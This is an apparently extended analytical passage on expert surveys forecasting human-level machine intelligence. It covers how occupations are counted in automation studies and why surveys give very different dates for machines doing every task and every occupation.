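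| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Walsh's experts were more cautious than his non-experts, as he had predicted. The median year for a 50 per cent chance was 2061 among his AI experts and 2065 among his robotics experts, but 2039 among the non-experts, which almost matched Müller and Bostrom's 2040. The AGI participants explain only part of the gap between the two surveys, because even Müller and Bostrom's most cited authors had given 2050.

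Some of the remaining difference may come from how Walsh asked the question. His respondents chose from a fixed list of 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and Walsh estimated the medians by interpolating between the nearest dates. The experts' medians for a 90 per cent chance, 2109 and 2118, are later than any year listed, so they depend on an assumption about what "after 2100" means. The medians for a 50 per cent chance are more reliable because they fall between listed years, but interpolation across the wide gap from 2050 to 2075 is imprecise.

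Walsh also asked when "a computer" would meet the same standard, where Müller and Bostrom had written "one that can". "A computer" sounds more like a single machine, but one computer can run any number of separate programs. The phrase may also have led some respondents to leave out physical jobs, or to assume that a computer would have to control robots. Walsh kept "most" and "typical human", with the same ambiguities.

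### Occupations at risk and dates for HLMI

Before they reached the HLMI question, Walsh's respondents judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation in the next two decades. Walsh took the occupations from Frey and Osborne's 2013 study of automation and presented them in seven sets of ten, with a link beside each occupation to a description of the work. AI experts judged an average of 31.1 occupations to be at risk and robotics experts 29.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The non-experts' average, based on 473 responses, was 36.5, significantly higher than either expert group's.

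Respondents who expected HLMI later tended to judge fewer occupations to be at risk. Walsh plotted the average number of at-risk occupations against the year respondents gave for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI and found a clear trend, though he gives no correlation coefficient. He concluded that the two sets of predictions were consistent.

The trend does not establish that respondents understood "professions" as occupations like the 70 on the list, or that they reached their HLMI date by estimating when machines would have taken over most of them. Someone who expects rapid progress in AI will tend to give an early date for HLMI and a high number of threatened occupations. This holds whatever they think a profession is, and whether they require one machine for all the work or allow thousands. Part of the trend may also reflect the difference between the groups, since the experts gave both later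 dates and lower numbers.

The size of the numbers is more informative than the trend. The median AI expert judged 33 of the 70 occupations to be at risk by about 2037, three short of a majority, yet the median AI expert's year for an even chance of HLMI was 2061. If experts counted any collection of machines as HLMI, took "most" to mean more than half, and considered an occupation at risk only if a machine would be able to do it, then they expected machines to need another 24 years to master three more occupations. That is hard to believe, so the typical expert probably did not hold all three assumptions.

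It is impossible to tell which of them failed. Experts may have required one system to do everything, or they may have thought that "most" meant 80 or 90 per cent. They may also have judged an occupation to be at risk when machines could take over many of its tasks, or do it more cheaply but less well. The list itself may also explain the gap, because Frey and Osborne had chosen occupations that they could classify with confidence, and experts may have thought the rest of the economy harder to automate. The non-experts' answers do not have the same gap. Their median was 37 occupations by about 2037, a small majority, and their median year for HLMI was 2039. That fits the collective reading if "most" means a simple majority, but it could be a coincidence.

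The order of the questions may also have mattered. Müller and Bostrom asked about research approaches first, to make respondents think about what building HLMI would involve. Walsh's respondents had just judged 70 occupations, which could have made them think of HLMI as many machines, each doing one job. AI Impacts found in 2016 that asking about specific jobs first greatly changed HLMI forecasts. To learn how his respondents understood the definition, Walsh would have had to ask them how many of the 70 occupations a computer must be able to do, and whether the same program must do them all.

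## Counting occupations in the automation studies

Walsh took his 70 occupations from a study in which two Oxford researchers estimated what share of American jobs machines might take over. Anyone making such an estimate must choose a list of occupations and a way of counting them, choices that Müller and Bostrom left to their respondents. These choices can greatly change the result. In 2013 the Oxford researchers put 47 per cent of US jobs at high risk of automation. Three years later another team put the share at 9 per cent, although it used the earlier study's judgements of what machines could do.

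### How official lists divide work

The US government's main list of occupations is the *Standard Occupational Classification* (SOC), which groups jobs with similar duties and, in some cases, similar skills or training. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification and Coding Structure* (2017) divides 23 major groups, such as management, into 98 minor groups, then 459 broad occupations and finally 867 detailed occupations.

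The US Department of Labor also maintains O\*NET, a database of the tasks, skills and knowledge that each occupation involves. O\*NET divides some SOC occupations further, for a total of 1,016, and has data on 923 of them. It also lists 56,495 more specific job titles. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, publishes the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO) for comparisons between countries. The 2008 version has 10 major groups, 43 sub-major groups, 130 minor groups and 436 unit groups, so its finest level has about half as many categories as the SOC's.

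These numbers partly reflect the cost of collecting data. The US government's 1991 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* had more than 12,000 entries. According to the National Academies' *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010), two expert panels thought it too expensive and slow to gather data on so many, and recommended that its successor, O\*NET, combine them into fewer categories. The lower count therefore doesn't mean that American work became correspondingly simpler. A majority of occupations would be 434 on the SOC's detailed list, 509 on O\*NET's and more than 6,000 in the old dictionary.

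### Abbott on the boundaries of professions

An official list records which work people do under which title, but not how the work came to be divided that way. The sociologist Andrew Abbott offered an explanation in his 1988 book *The System of Professions*. He described professions as groups that compete for control, or "jurisdiction", over problems that their expertise can solve. A 2019 review, also titled *The system of professions*, gives some of his examples. Psychotherapists took over some of the clergy's work, while lawyers and accountants negotiated a division of work that suited both.

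For Abbott, an occupation is a profession only if its members have abstract knowledge that they can use to redefine their problems and claim new ones. Understanding Society's *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes a passage that uses medicine as an example, because it had recently taken over alcoholism, obesity and hyperactivity in children. A licence or a code of ethics is not enough, since beauticians can be licensed and estate agents can have a code of ethics.

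If "professions" had Abbott's meaning, Müller and Bostrom's question would exclude most of the workforce, including truck drivers, cashiers and care workers. The remaining work would consist largely of diagnosing problems and deciding what to do about them. Machines would still need bodies for surgery, but software alone could handle a much larger share of the occupations.

Abbott also expected technology to move the boundaries, either by weakening a profession's hold on its work or by creating new work for professions to compete for. Librarians once regarded cataloguing as an esoteric skill, but after they codified it, the work passed to clerical staff. A program that can only catalogue books cannot do a whole occupation while cataloguing is just one part of a librarian's job, but it can when a library employs clerks only to catalogue, even though the program has not improved.

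Technology can also make an occupation harder to automate. If librarians hand their routine work to machines and take on new problems, machines may be able to do everything librarians did in 1950 but not a librarian's job today. An occupation can disappear, as buggy whip making did in Nilsson's example, or keep its title while its tasks change. A forecaster who wants a fixed target therefore needs a dated list of job titles and a dated description of the tasks in each job.

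### Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne started from the 2010 version of O\*NET, which described 903 occupations. They merged some of these to match the SOC categories for which the government publishes employment figures. For example, they combined accountants and auditors, which were separate in O\*NET, into one occupation. After removing categories without data, they had 702 occupations.

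Frey and Osborne judged only 70 of the occupations in their study directly. Together with a group of machine learning researchers, they read the O\*NET description of each and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could perform the job's tasks, given enough data. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks and 0 otherwise, and they chose the occupations whose labels they felt most confident about. By Walsh's count, 37 of the 70 received a 1.

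Frey and Osborne trained a statistical classifier to extend these judgements to the other 632 occupations. They had identified three kinds of work as bottlenecks for automation: perceiving and handling objects in irregular surroundings, creative work, and work that depends on social intelligence. For each occupation they took nine O\*NET ratings related to these bottlenecks, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The ratings measure the level of ability the work demands. On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level, packing oranges quickly a medium level and open-heart surgery a high level.

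From the 70 labelled examples, the classifier learned a function $f$ that gives each occupation a score based on its nine ratings $x$. It then converted the score into a probability that machines could do the whole occupation:

$$P(\text{automatable} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(x)}}.$$

A score of zero gives a probability of one half, and higher scores give probabilities closer to one. Frey and Osborne tested the method by training the classifier on a random half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half. They repeated this for 100 random splits. The classifier scored nearly 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

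This result means the labels followed a consistent pattern in the nine ratings. They could still have been wrong, because the researchers might have consistently misjudged some kinds of work. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that their labels were uncertain and that nobody could confirm an occupation was automatable until someone had automated it.

Frey and Osborne classed an occupation as high-risk if its probability of automation was above 70 per cent. High-risk occupations employed 47 per cent of US workers, medium-risk ones 19 per cent and low-risk ones 33 per cent. They thought that machines might be able to do the high-risk occupations within "perhaps a decade or two", but did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate. That would also depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public acceptance.

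The 47 per cent figure counts workers, so a large occupation adds more to it than a small one. It also fits the collective reading of HLMI, because Frey and Osborne asked only whether "equipment" could do the tasks, without limiting the number of machines. One device could do some of a warehouse worker's tasks and a second device the rest. If machines could do all the high-risk occupations, they could do the work of almost, but not quite, most workers.

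The labels also reflect what researchers believed in 2013. Frey and Osborne argued that social intelligence was a bottleneck partly because no chat program had convinced the judges of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, that it was human. A group that labelled the same 70 occupations today would have very different systems in mind, so the 47 per cent estimate is of little use for judging current AI.

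### Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's 9 per cent

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same occupation often do quite different work. They estimated a separate probability for each worker, using an international survey of adult skills in which people reported the tasks they did in their jobs.

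Arntz and colleagues matched Frey and Osborne's probabilities to American respondents by occupation, rather than asking experts to judge the tasks afresh. They then estimated how the probabilities varied with the respondents' tasks and with other characteristics, such as education, income and firm size. The survey recorded occupations only at ISCO's second level, so a respondent might belong to any of several detailed occupations, each with its own probability. At first, they gave all the possible probabilities equal weight. They then gave more weight to those closest to the model's prediction for that person, re-estimated the model and repeated the process until the weights settled.

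With the same 70 per cent threshold, only 9 per cent of American workers were at high risk. The average across the study's 21 countries was also 9 per cent, with a range from 6 per cent in Korea and Estonia to 12 per cent in Germany and Austria.

Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation, and retail salespeople 92 per cent. Arntz and colleagues found in another survey that only 24 per cent of the clerks and 4 per cent of the salespeople did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Out of 100 salespeople, Frey and Osborne would put all of them in the high-risk category, while a researcher who excluded anyone whose job involved either kind of interaction would put at most four there.

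The other 96 are not necessarily safe. A bookkeeper may discuss invoices with a colleague just because the office works that way, and software might produce the same accounts without any discussion. Arntz and colleagues looked at what workers do, which can include tasks an employer could drop. Frey and Osborne made some allowance for this by considering whether employers could simplify a job's tasks to make them easier to automate. The two teams therefore differ partly on whether a machine must do everything the worker does or only deliver what the employer pays for.

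Statistical methods may also explain part of the fall from 47 to 9 per cent. Frey and Osborne's probabilities cluster near zero and one, perhaps because they trained their classifier on the clearest cases. Arntz and colleagues' estimates lie closer to the middle, which they attribute to the variety of tasks within occupations. Their use of regression may also contribute, because its predictions usually vary less than the data behind them, even if the model leaves nothing important out. With a cut-off at 70 per cent, a modest shift towards the middle can remove many workers from the high-risk group, including those whose probability falls only from 75 to 65 per cent.

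A later OECD study also shows how much the count depends on the cut-off. The study, summarised in the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018), assessed the tasks within jobs in 32 countries. It found 14 per cent of jobs highly vulnerable, again with a threshold of 70 per cent, and classed a further 32 per cent, just below that threshold, as "quite" vulnerable. Together these make 46 per cent, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's figure for the United States, though the match may be a coincidence because the countries and definitions differ.

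### Three ways to count "most"

Both teams counted workers, but "most professions" could also refer to job titles or working hours. An invented economy of 100 workers shows how much the three counts can differ. Forty people work in care, 30 in shops, 20 as clerks, five as engineers and five as lawyers, all for the same hours. Machines can do all the work of the clerks, engineers and lawyers, 80 per cent of shop work by time, and no care work.

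Machines can completely do three of the five occupations, so a count by title gives 60 per cent, a majority. A count by workers gives only 30 per cent, because only 30 of the 100 workers are in those three occupations. A count by hours gives 54 per cent, again a majority, because it also includes 80 per cent of the shop workers' hours, equivalent to another 24 people.

In general, let an economy have $n$ occupations and $W$ workers who all work the same hours. Let $w_i$ be the number of workers in occupation $i$ and $a_i$ the share of their time that goes on tasks machines can do. Then

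$$C_{title} = \frac{|\{i : a_i = 1\}|}{n}, \qquad C_{workers} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i\,:\,a_i = 1} w_i, \qquad C_{hours} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i w_i.$$

The count by hours is never lower than the count by workers. Both include all of the occupations that machines can do completely, but only the count by hours also includes part of the others.

If the statisticians revised the list to divide care into nursing, childcare and help for elderly people at home, machines would be able to do three occupations out of seven, or 43 per cent, and would no longer meet "most" by title. The statisticians might instead divide shop work into till-and-stock work, with 24 people, and customer advice, with six. If machines could do all of the till-and-stock work and none of the advice, the count by workers would rise from 30 to 54 per cent.

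| List of occupations | By title | By workers | By hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five | 3 of 5 (60%) | 30% | 54% |
| Care divided into three | 3 of 7 (43%) | 30% | 54% |
| Shop work divided into two | 4 of 6 (67%) | 54% | 54% |

The machines have the same abilities in every row. A finer list of occupations can raise or lower the count by title, depending on whether the statisticians divide occupations that machines can do or ones they cannot. It can never lower the count by workers, because machines that can do all of an occupation can also do each part of it, and dividing an occupation they can only partly do may separate out a part they can do completely. The count by hours stays the same because the total amount of work has not changed.

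Whether shop work counts as one occupation or two depends on who does what. If 24 people already work only on tills and stock, the old list combined a job that machines could do with other shop work, and a statistician can correct this by adding a category. If all 30 people divide their time between tills and stock and other work, the employer would first have to reorganise the shop so that each person did only one kind.

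Arntz and colleagues found a smaller share of workers in automatable jobs than Frey and Osborne did. They divided the workforce more finely, down to the individual, but they also used different information about the work. Frey and Osborne treated retail sales as a job that machines could probably do in full. Arntz and colleagues used workers' own reports, which included interactive tasks that the researchers considered hard to automate. The finer division alone could not have reduced the share if the two teams had agreed on which tasks salespeople perform and which of those tasks machines can do.

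### How few occupations hold half the workforce

A few occupations employ a large share of all workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) covers about 830 occupations, which employed a total of 155,495,730 workers in May 2025. Home health and personal care aides were the largest group, at 4.3 million, while the smallest included mathematicians, at 2,030, and farm labour contractors, at 310.

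WageDex's *Largest Occupations by Employment* ranks the 50 largest occupations in the same data. Its figures for the top 46 add up to 77.67 million workers, or 49.95 per cent of the total. Adding the 47th, industrial truck and tractor operators, brings the share to 50.45 per cent. Half of the workers in the survey are therefore in 47 of about 830 occupations, or less than 6 per cent of them.

Machines that could do only those 47 occupations could do the jobs of over 50 per cent of workers, but these make up under 6 per cent of occupation titles. If machines could do only the other occupations, they would cover about 94 per cent of titles and just under 50 per cent of workers.

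According to WageDex's *The Largest-Employment US Occupations and What They Pay (2026)* (2026), the ten largest occupations employ 21 per cent of US workers. Besides the care aides, they include retail salespeople, fast food workers, nurses, cashiers, shelf stockers and people who move freight by hand. At most three of the ten (general managers, customer service representatives and office clerks) work mainly at a desk. Software without a robot body could therefore automate a large share of job titles, including actuaries, statisticians and many kinds of analyst, long before it automated the jobs of a similar share of workers.

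The figure of 47 also depends on which workers the survey covers and how it divides them into occupations. The survey leaves out the self-employed, the armed forces, most of agriculture, and people who work for private households. It also lists marketing managers and sales managers separately. If they were combined, as they are at the SOC's broader level, they would have 1,032,320 workers and rank among the largest occupations, and it would take 46 occupations to reach half instead of 47. Merging categories throughout the list would change the number much more.

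### Fine division and narrow systems

When a list divides work into more occupations, a machine has to do less to cover a whole one. For example, a program might be able to do everything a marketing manager does but not manage a sales team. It could do one whole occupation on the SOC's detailed list, with 395,240 workers, but none on the broader list, which counts marketing and sales managers as one occupation.

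Frey and Osborne put paralegals and legal assistants in the high-risk category and lawyers in the low-risk one, and they expected legal research software to complement lawyers' work for some time. A program that could do all of a paralegal's work would automate a whole occupation because law firms employ separate people to do that work. In a country where lawyers did their own research and paperwork, the same program would only speed up part of a lawyer's job.

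A fine enough list would have a separate occupation for every task. Nobody could then do only part of an occupation, so the count by workers would equal the count by hours. A narrow system that did one task could do a whole "profession", and enough such systems together would meet the collective reading.

A very coarse list has the opposite effect. If each of the SOC's 23 major groups counts as one profession, and each profession needs a single machine that can do all of its work, very few narrow systems could cover even one group. The management group, for example, includes chief executives, farm managers and people who run funeral homes. On a list with only one entry, "work", the collective reading would require one machine that could do everything. The difference between many narrow systems and one general system therefore depends partly on how broadly the list defines a profession, so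 two forecasters can both accept the collective reading and still disagree about how general each machine has to be.

Counting by hours avoids this problem because the total does not depend on the list of occupations. The forecaster only has to decide which tasks machines can do and how much time people spend on them. Tasks have uncertain boundaries too, but dividing a task in two does not change the total as long as the forecaster counts the parts that machines can do.

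### The work of joining tasks together

The main objection to counting by hours is that a job also includes coordinating its tasks. A shop assistant who is restocking a shelf may notice that a customer looks lost, stop to help, learn that a product is missing and order more of it. Each of these tasks could appear on a list, and a separate machine might be able to do each one. But the assistant also decides when to switch between tasks, and uses what the customer said when placing the order. This coordination takes almost no extra time, so a survey of working hours would hardly record it.

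The omission could make a large difference. In the extreme case, machines could do every listed task separately, but every occupation would still need a person to choose the next task and carry information between tasks. The count by hours would then be close to 100 per cent, and the counts by title and by workers would be zero.

The work of joining tasks together is easier to count when O\*NET lists it as a task. It lists meeting board members and staff to coordinate activities as a task for chief executives, so a careful forecaster could include the hours they spend on it. Those hours would not include the joining that a single worker does while doing other tasks.

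Employers can also reorganise work so that less joining is needed. Frey and Osborne point to the assembly line, which turned the varied work of an artisan into repetitive tasks for factory workers. They also mention prefabricated buildings, whose parts robots can make under controlled conditions in a factory, while workers on a building site have to adapt to the weather and an irregular layout. Machines that could not have replaced the artisan or the builder might then produce the same goods.

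Reorganising work does not remove all of the need to coordinate it, because someone still has to design the assembly line and deal with faults that affect several stages. In the invented economy, if shop work were divided into two jobs, the customer advisers would have to find out what was in stock from the person or machine that filled the shelves. A general system that did both jobs could use what it learned in one to do the other. Narrow systems would need a person or another program to connect them, and the count by hours leaves out that work unless someone lists it as a task.

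## Surveys that ask about every task and every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, asking some when machines could do every task and others when machines could do every occupation. The forecast dates for every occupation have been 56 to 104 years later than those for every task. This gap is unexpected, because machines that could do every task people do at work could presumably do every occupation too, or would need only the further ability to join the tasks together.

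### From most professions to every task

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first of these surveys, which 352 machine learning researchers answered in 2016. The paper made Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI "more demanding" by requiring that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

These surveys replace "most" with "every", so a single task that machines cannot do is enough to prevent HLMI. Forecasters also don't have to choose between counting occupations by title, by workers or by hours, because all three counts reach 100 per cent at the same time when machines can do every task.

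The unit is now the task instead of the profession, so forecasters no longer need to decide where one profession ends and another begins. But tasks have no clear boundaries either, since the term covers loading a dishwasher and, arguably, running a hospital.

Machines must also be "better" than "human workers", not just as good as "a typical human". A surgical robot therefore has to outperform surgeons, though it is unclear whether that means the average surgeon or the best one.

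The last change is the condition on cost, which requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. In the later surveys, respondents were also told to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being eligible for a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

Grace and colleagues wanted to capture "human-level AI" or "general AI", as opposed to narrow AI. But their definition refers to "machines" in the plural, so a different machine for each task would satisfy it. Such a collection would be less narrow than it sounds, because people's tasks at work include designing AI systems. Some of the machines would therefore have to be able to build new ones, as in Drexler's model of AI services.

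AI Impacts' other milestone is full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when this is true of all occupations. Grace and colleagues write that "for any occupation, machines could be built" to do the work. This comes close to stating the collective reading explicitly, because it applies to each occupation separately and allows the machines to differ.

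### The forecasts from 2016 to 2024

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Half of them received the probabilities 10, 50 and 90 per cent and supplied the years. The other half received three future years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. If $F_i(y)$ is the probability that respondent $i$ gives to the milestone by year $y$, the group's forecast is the average of the $n$ curves:

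$$\bar F(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(y).$$

The headline date is the year in which $\bar F(y)$ reaches 50 per cent. It can differ from the median of the individual dates. Suppose three people see an even chance of HLMI by 2030, 2040 and 2100, so that their median is 2040. If the probabilities they give for 2040 are 60, 50 and 10 per cent, the average is only 40 per cent, and the group's date will be later than 2040. Fitting the curves and combining them both involve choices, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

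Of the 2,778 researchers who responded to the 2023 survey, 1,714 answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the question about FAOL. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116.

A fourth survey followed in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian business press, the date for HLMI moved to 2042 and the date for every occupation to 2098. HLMI still meant that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

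| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance, every task (HLMI) | 50% chance, every occupation (FAOL) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some published figures differ from these by a year or two. For example, AI Impacts first gave the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, then moved it to 2060 after small changes to its code and data cleaning.

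The difference has shrunk since 2022, but mainly because respondents now expect both milestones sooner. In proportion, the two forecasts are further apart than they were in 2016, when respondents expected to wait 45 years for HLMI and 120 for FAOL, or 2.7 times as long. In 2024 they expected to wait 18 and 74 years, or 4.1 times as long.

The 2024 respondents had all published in 2023 at one of six leading venues, and about 10 per cent of those invited took part. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors think it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. The answers also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, so the 2042 forecast is not current, even though it was published recently.

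### Why the dates are in the wrong order

An occupation can be thought of as one large task or as a bundle of smaller ones. If it is one large task, machines that can do every task can do every occupation by definition, so HLMI cannot come before FAOL:

$$T_{FAOL} \le T_{HLMI}.$$

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, FAOL might come slightly later than HLMI, because combining the tasks could make the whole occupation cost more to automate than all the tasks separately. But if combining them counts as a task, machines must already be able to do it for HLMI to exist.

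If every respondent thought FAOL at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, the average probabilities would have the same order. The two questions went to different people, but chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random within the same pool of researchers and the gap has appeared in all four surveys.

The ambiguity about narrow and general systems also does not explain why respondents expect HLMI decades before FAOL. A respondent might read "every task" as requiring one general system, and "for any occupation, machines could be built" as allowing many narrow ones. But on that reading HLMI would be harder to reach than FAOL and should come later.

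In *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, the writer asks whether the experts really expect people to have AI that does everything better than humans can but leave it largely unused for generations. For part of that time, AI would also do AI research better and more cheaply than humans.

### Testing the explanations

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the difference, and Portfolio reports the same of the 2024 survey. The preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggests several possible causes, some of which can be checked against the surveys' other results.

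One candidate is an instruction that came only before the HLMI question. Those respondents were to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", while those who answered about FAOL could allow for wars, pandemics or other disasters. A rough calculation shows how much disruption they would have had to expect. In 2023 the HLMI forecast reached 10 per cent in 2027 and 50 per cent in 2047, so a straight line between those points gives 30 per cent in 2037. The FAOL forecast for 2037 was 10 per cent. Suppose that the two milestones are the same event, and that $q$ is the chance of a disruption by 2037 that prevents it from happening by then. If $q$ does not depend on how fast AI would otherwise progress, then

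$$0.30 \times (1-q) = 0.10, \qquad q = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The respondents would have had to think such a disruption was twice as likely to happen within 14 years as not. Some may have thought so, but it is hard to believe that the average AI researcher did. The missing instruction could explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it.

A second possible explanation is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could fully automate four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also named an existing occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. These questions may have led them to think of the hardest cases, whereas someone asked about "every task" may never have thought of a particular difficult task. This explanation is plausible, given how much question order affected HLMI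 forecasts in 2016.

The 2016 results suggest that the problem starts before the final question, however. Grace and colleagues broke down the dates by where respondents had been undergraduates. In years from 2016, the forecasts for a 50 per cent chance were:

| Undergraduate education | Every task (HLMI) | AI researcher | Every occupation (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 30 | 109 | 104 |
| North America | 74 | 124 | 169 |

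To reach HLMI, machines must master an AI researcher's tasks, among others. Yet both groups gave a much later date for automating this one occupation than for HLMI. Because the same inconsistency appears with a single job, the word "all" in the definition of FAOL cannot fully explain it. Respondents educated in Asia even gave a date for automating AI researchers five years later than their date for automating all occupations, which include AI researcher, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

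The forecasts for truck driver and surgeon did not have this problem. The whole sample expected machines to be able to work as truck drivers by 2027 and as surgeons by 2053, both before its date for HLMI. Researchers may have found it especially hard to imagine a machine doing their own job, and an abstract phrase such as "every task" may not have brought that job to mind. By 2023 the forecast date for AI researcher had moved earlier, but the large gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates remained.

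The preprint also suggests that respondents might think of physical work when they consider occupations but not when they consider tasks. If so, they would expect slow progress in robotics to delay FAOL but not HLMI. Their other answers give this explanation little support. Grace and colleagues sorted the occupations that respondents had named as likely to be among the last to be automated. The largest category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment, sports and media with 39. Most people in the two largest categories do not do physical work, although some in the smaller ones do, such as surgeons and dancers.

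The forecasts for individual tasks are similar. In 2023 respondents expected it to take 17 years before a machine could wire a new house, 19 before one could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper, and 22 before one could prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. They evidently did not regard physical work as the hardest to automate.

Another possibility is that respondents gave the year in which employers would have automated every occupation, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. The mistake is easy to make because "automation of labor", unlike "machine intelligence", sounds like a change in the economy rather than a property of machines. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, a trade press article, presents the 2116 date as evidence of "a long lag between technical feasibility and societal transformation",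 although both questions were about feasibility. Nobody can check this explanation without asking respondents what they had in mind. It fits poorly with the late date for AI researcher, though, because AI companies would presumably be quick to use a machine that did AI research better and more cheaply than people.

The remaining explanation is a framing effect, in which people give different answers to questions that mean the same thing. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Both groups had the same definition, and the two formats are logically equivalent. If format alone can double the wait, a change from "task" to "occupation" might multiply it by more. But calling this a framing effect does not explain why "occupation" should produce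 later dates.

Changes between surveys also suggest that few respondents work out a date for HLMI by considering the tasks it includes. From 2022 to 2023, the forecasts for 32 specific tasks moved one year earlier on average, with 11 of them moving later, while the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. The shift for the tasks was much smaller even as a proportion of the time remaining, since respondents expected most of the tasks within about a decade, while HLMI went from 37 years away to 24.

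To help judge which of the two dates is closer to what researchers believe, Grace and colleagues' survey also offers respondents' estimates of how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had taken place since they began working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This favours the earlier date only weakly, because each projection covers one area of AI, and machines could reach human level in a typical area long before they did so in the slowest.

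### Similar dates for weaker and stronger definitions

Other things being equal, a group of experts should give a later date for "every task" than for "most professions". Grace and colleagues made this prediction about earlier surveys with less demanding definitions. Müller and Bostrom's results agree with it. Their median date for "most professions" was 2040, while AI Impacts' 2016 survey gave 2061 for "every task". But many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents came from conferences on artificial general intelligence and were unusually optimistic.

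Walsh's survey is a better comparison, because his AI experts had also published at leading conferences and he surveyed them less than a year later, in early 2017. He asked about "most human professions", with no condition on cost. Their median was 2061, the same year AI Impacts' respondents had given for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

The match partly depends on how the researchers combined the answers. AI Impacts' date of 2061 comes from its averaged curve, while Walsh reported a median, which he interpolated from a short list of years. When Grace and colleagues compared the two surveys, they gave their own median as 2057, which puts the stronger definition four years earlier than the weaker one. The surveys also asked the question differently. Walsh supplied probabilities and asked for years, while AI Impacts mixed this format with the reverse, supplying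 years and asking for probabilities, which produces later dates. If AI Impacts had used only Walsh's format, its date would probably have been earlier still.

Grace and colleagues called Walsh's question "almost identical" to theirs and took the similar dates as a sign that experts outside machine learning hold much the same views. But they had also described their definition as more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, which Walsh had copied almost word for word. If the more demanding wording made a large difference to the answers, similar dates would mean that Walsh's experts were more cautious about AI, not that the two groups agreed.

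Differences between the samples could easily hide an effect of wording. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 44 years earlier than those educated in North America. A modest change in the mix of nationalities could therefore shift the overall date by several years, enough to cancel out a real difference between "most professions" and "every task".

Careful respondents could also give nearly the same date for both definitions. Someone who expects a general system to do most human work may think it would soon learn the rest, and so place "every task" only a few years after "most professions". A respondent who expects a long series of narrow systems has more reason to separate the dates, because developers would have to automate the remaining tasks one by one. Similar dates could therefore mean that experts ignored the wording or that they pictured a general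 system, and these surveys cannot show which.

The difference between HLMI and FAOL is stronger evidence that respondents do not work through the definitions. The two questions went to random groups in the same survey, yet the dates were decades apart, in an order that is very hard to justify from the definitions. Respondents probably reacted more to what "task" and "occupation" brought to mind than to what the definitions required. A direct test of "most" against "every" would randomly assign the two wordings to similar respondents. Existing surveys are a poor substitute, partly because the wording often changes along with the sample. For example, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues reworded or altered many of the earlier questions for their 2019 follow-up.

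### The LEAP panel and non-physical work

The Forecasting Research Institute puts repeated rounds of questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It also questions "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting competitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports both groups' forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), made in April and May of that year. AGI here requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

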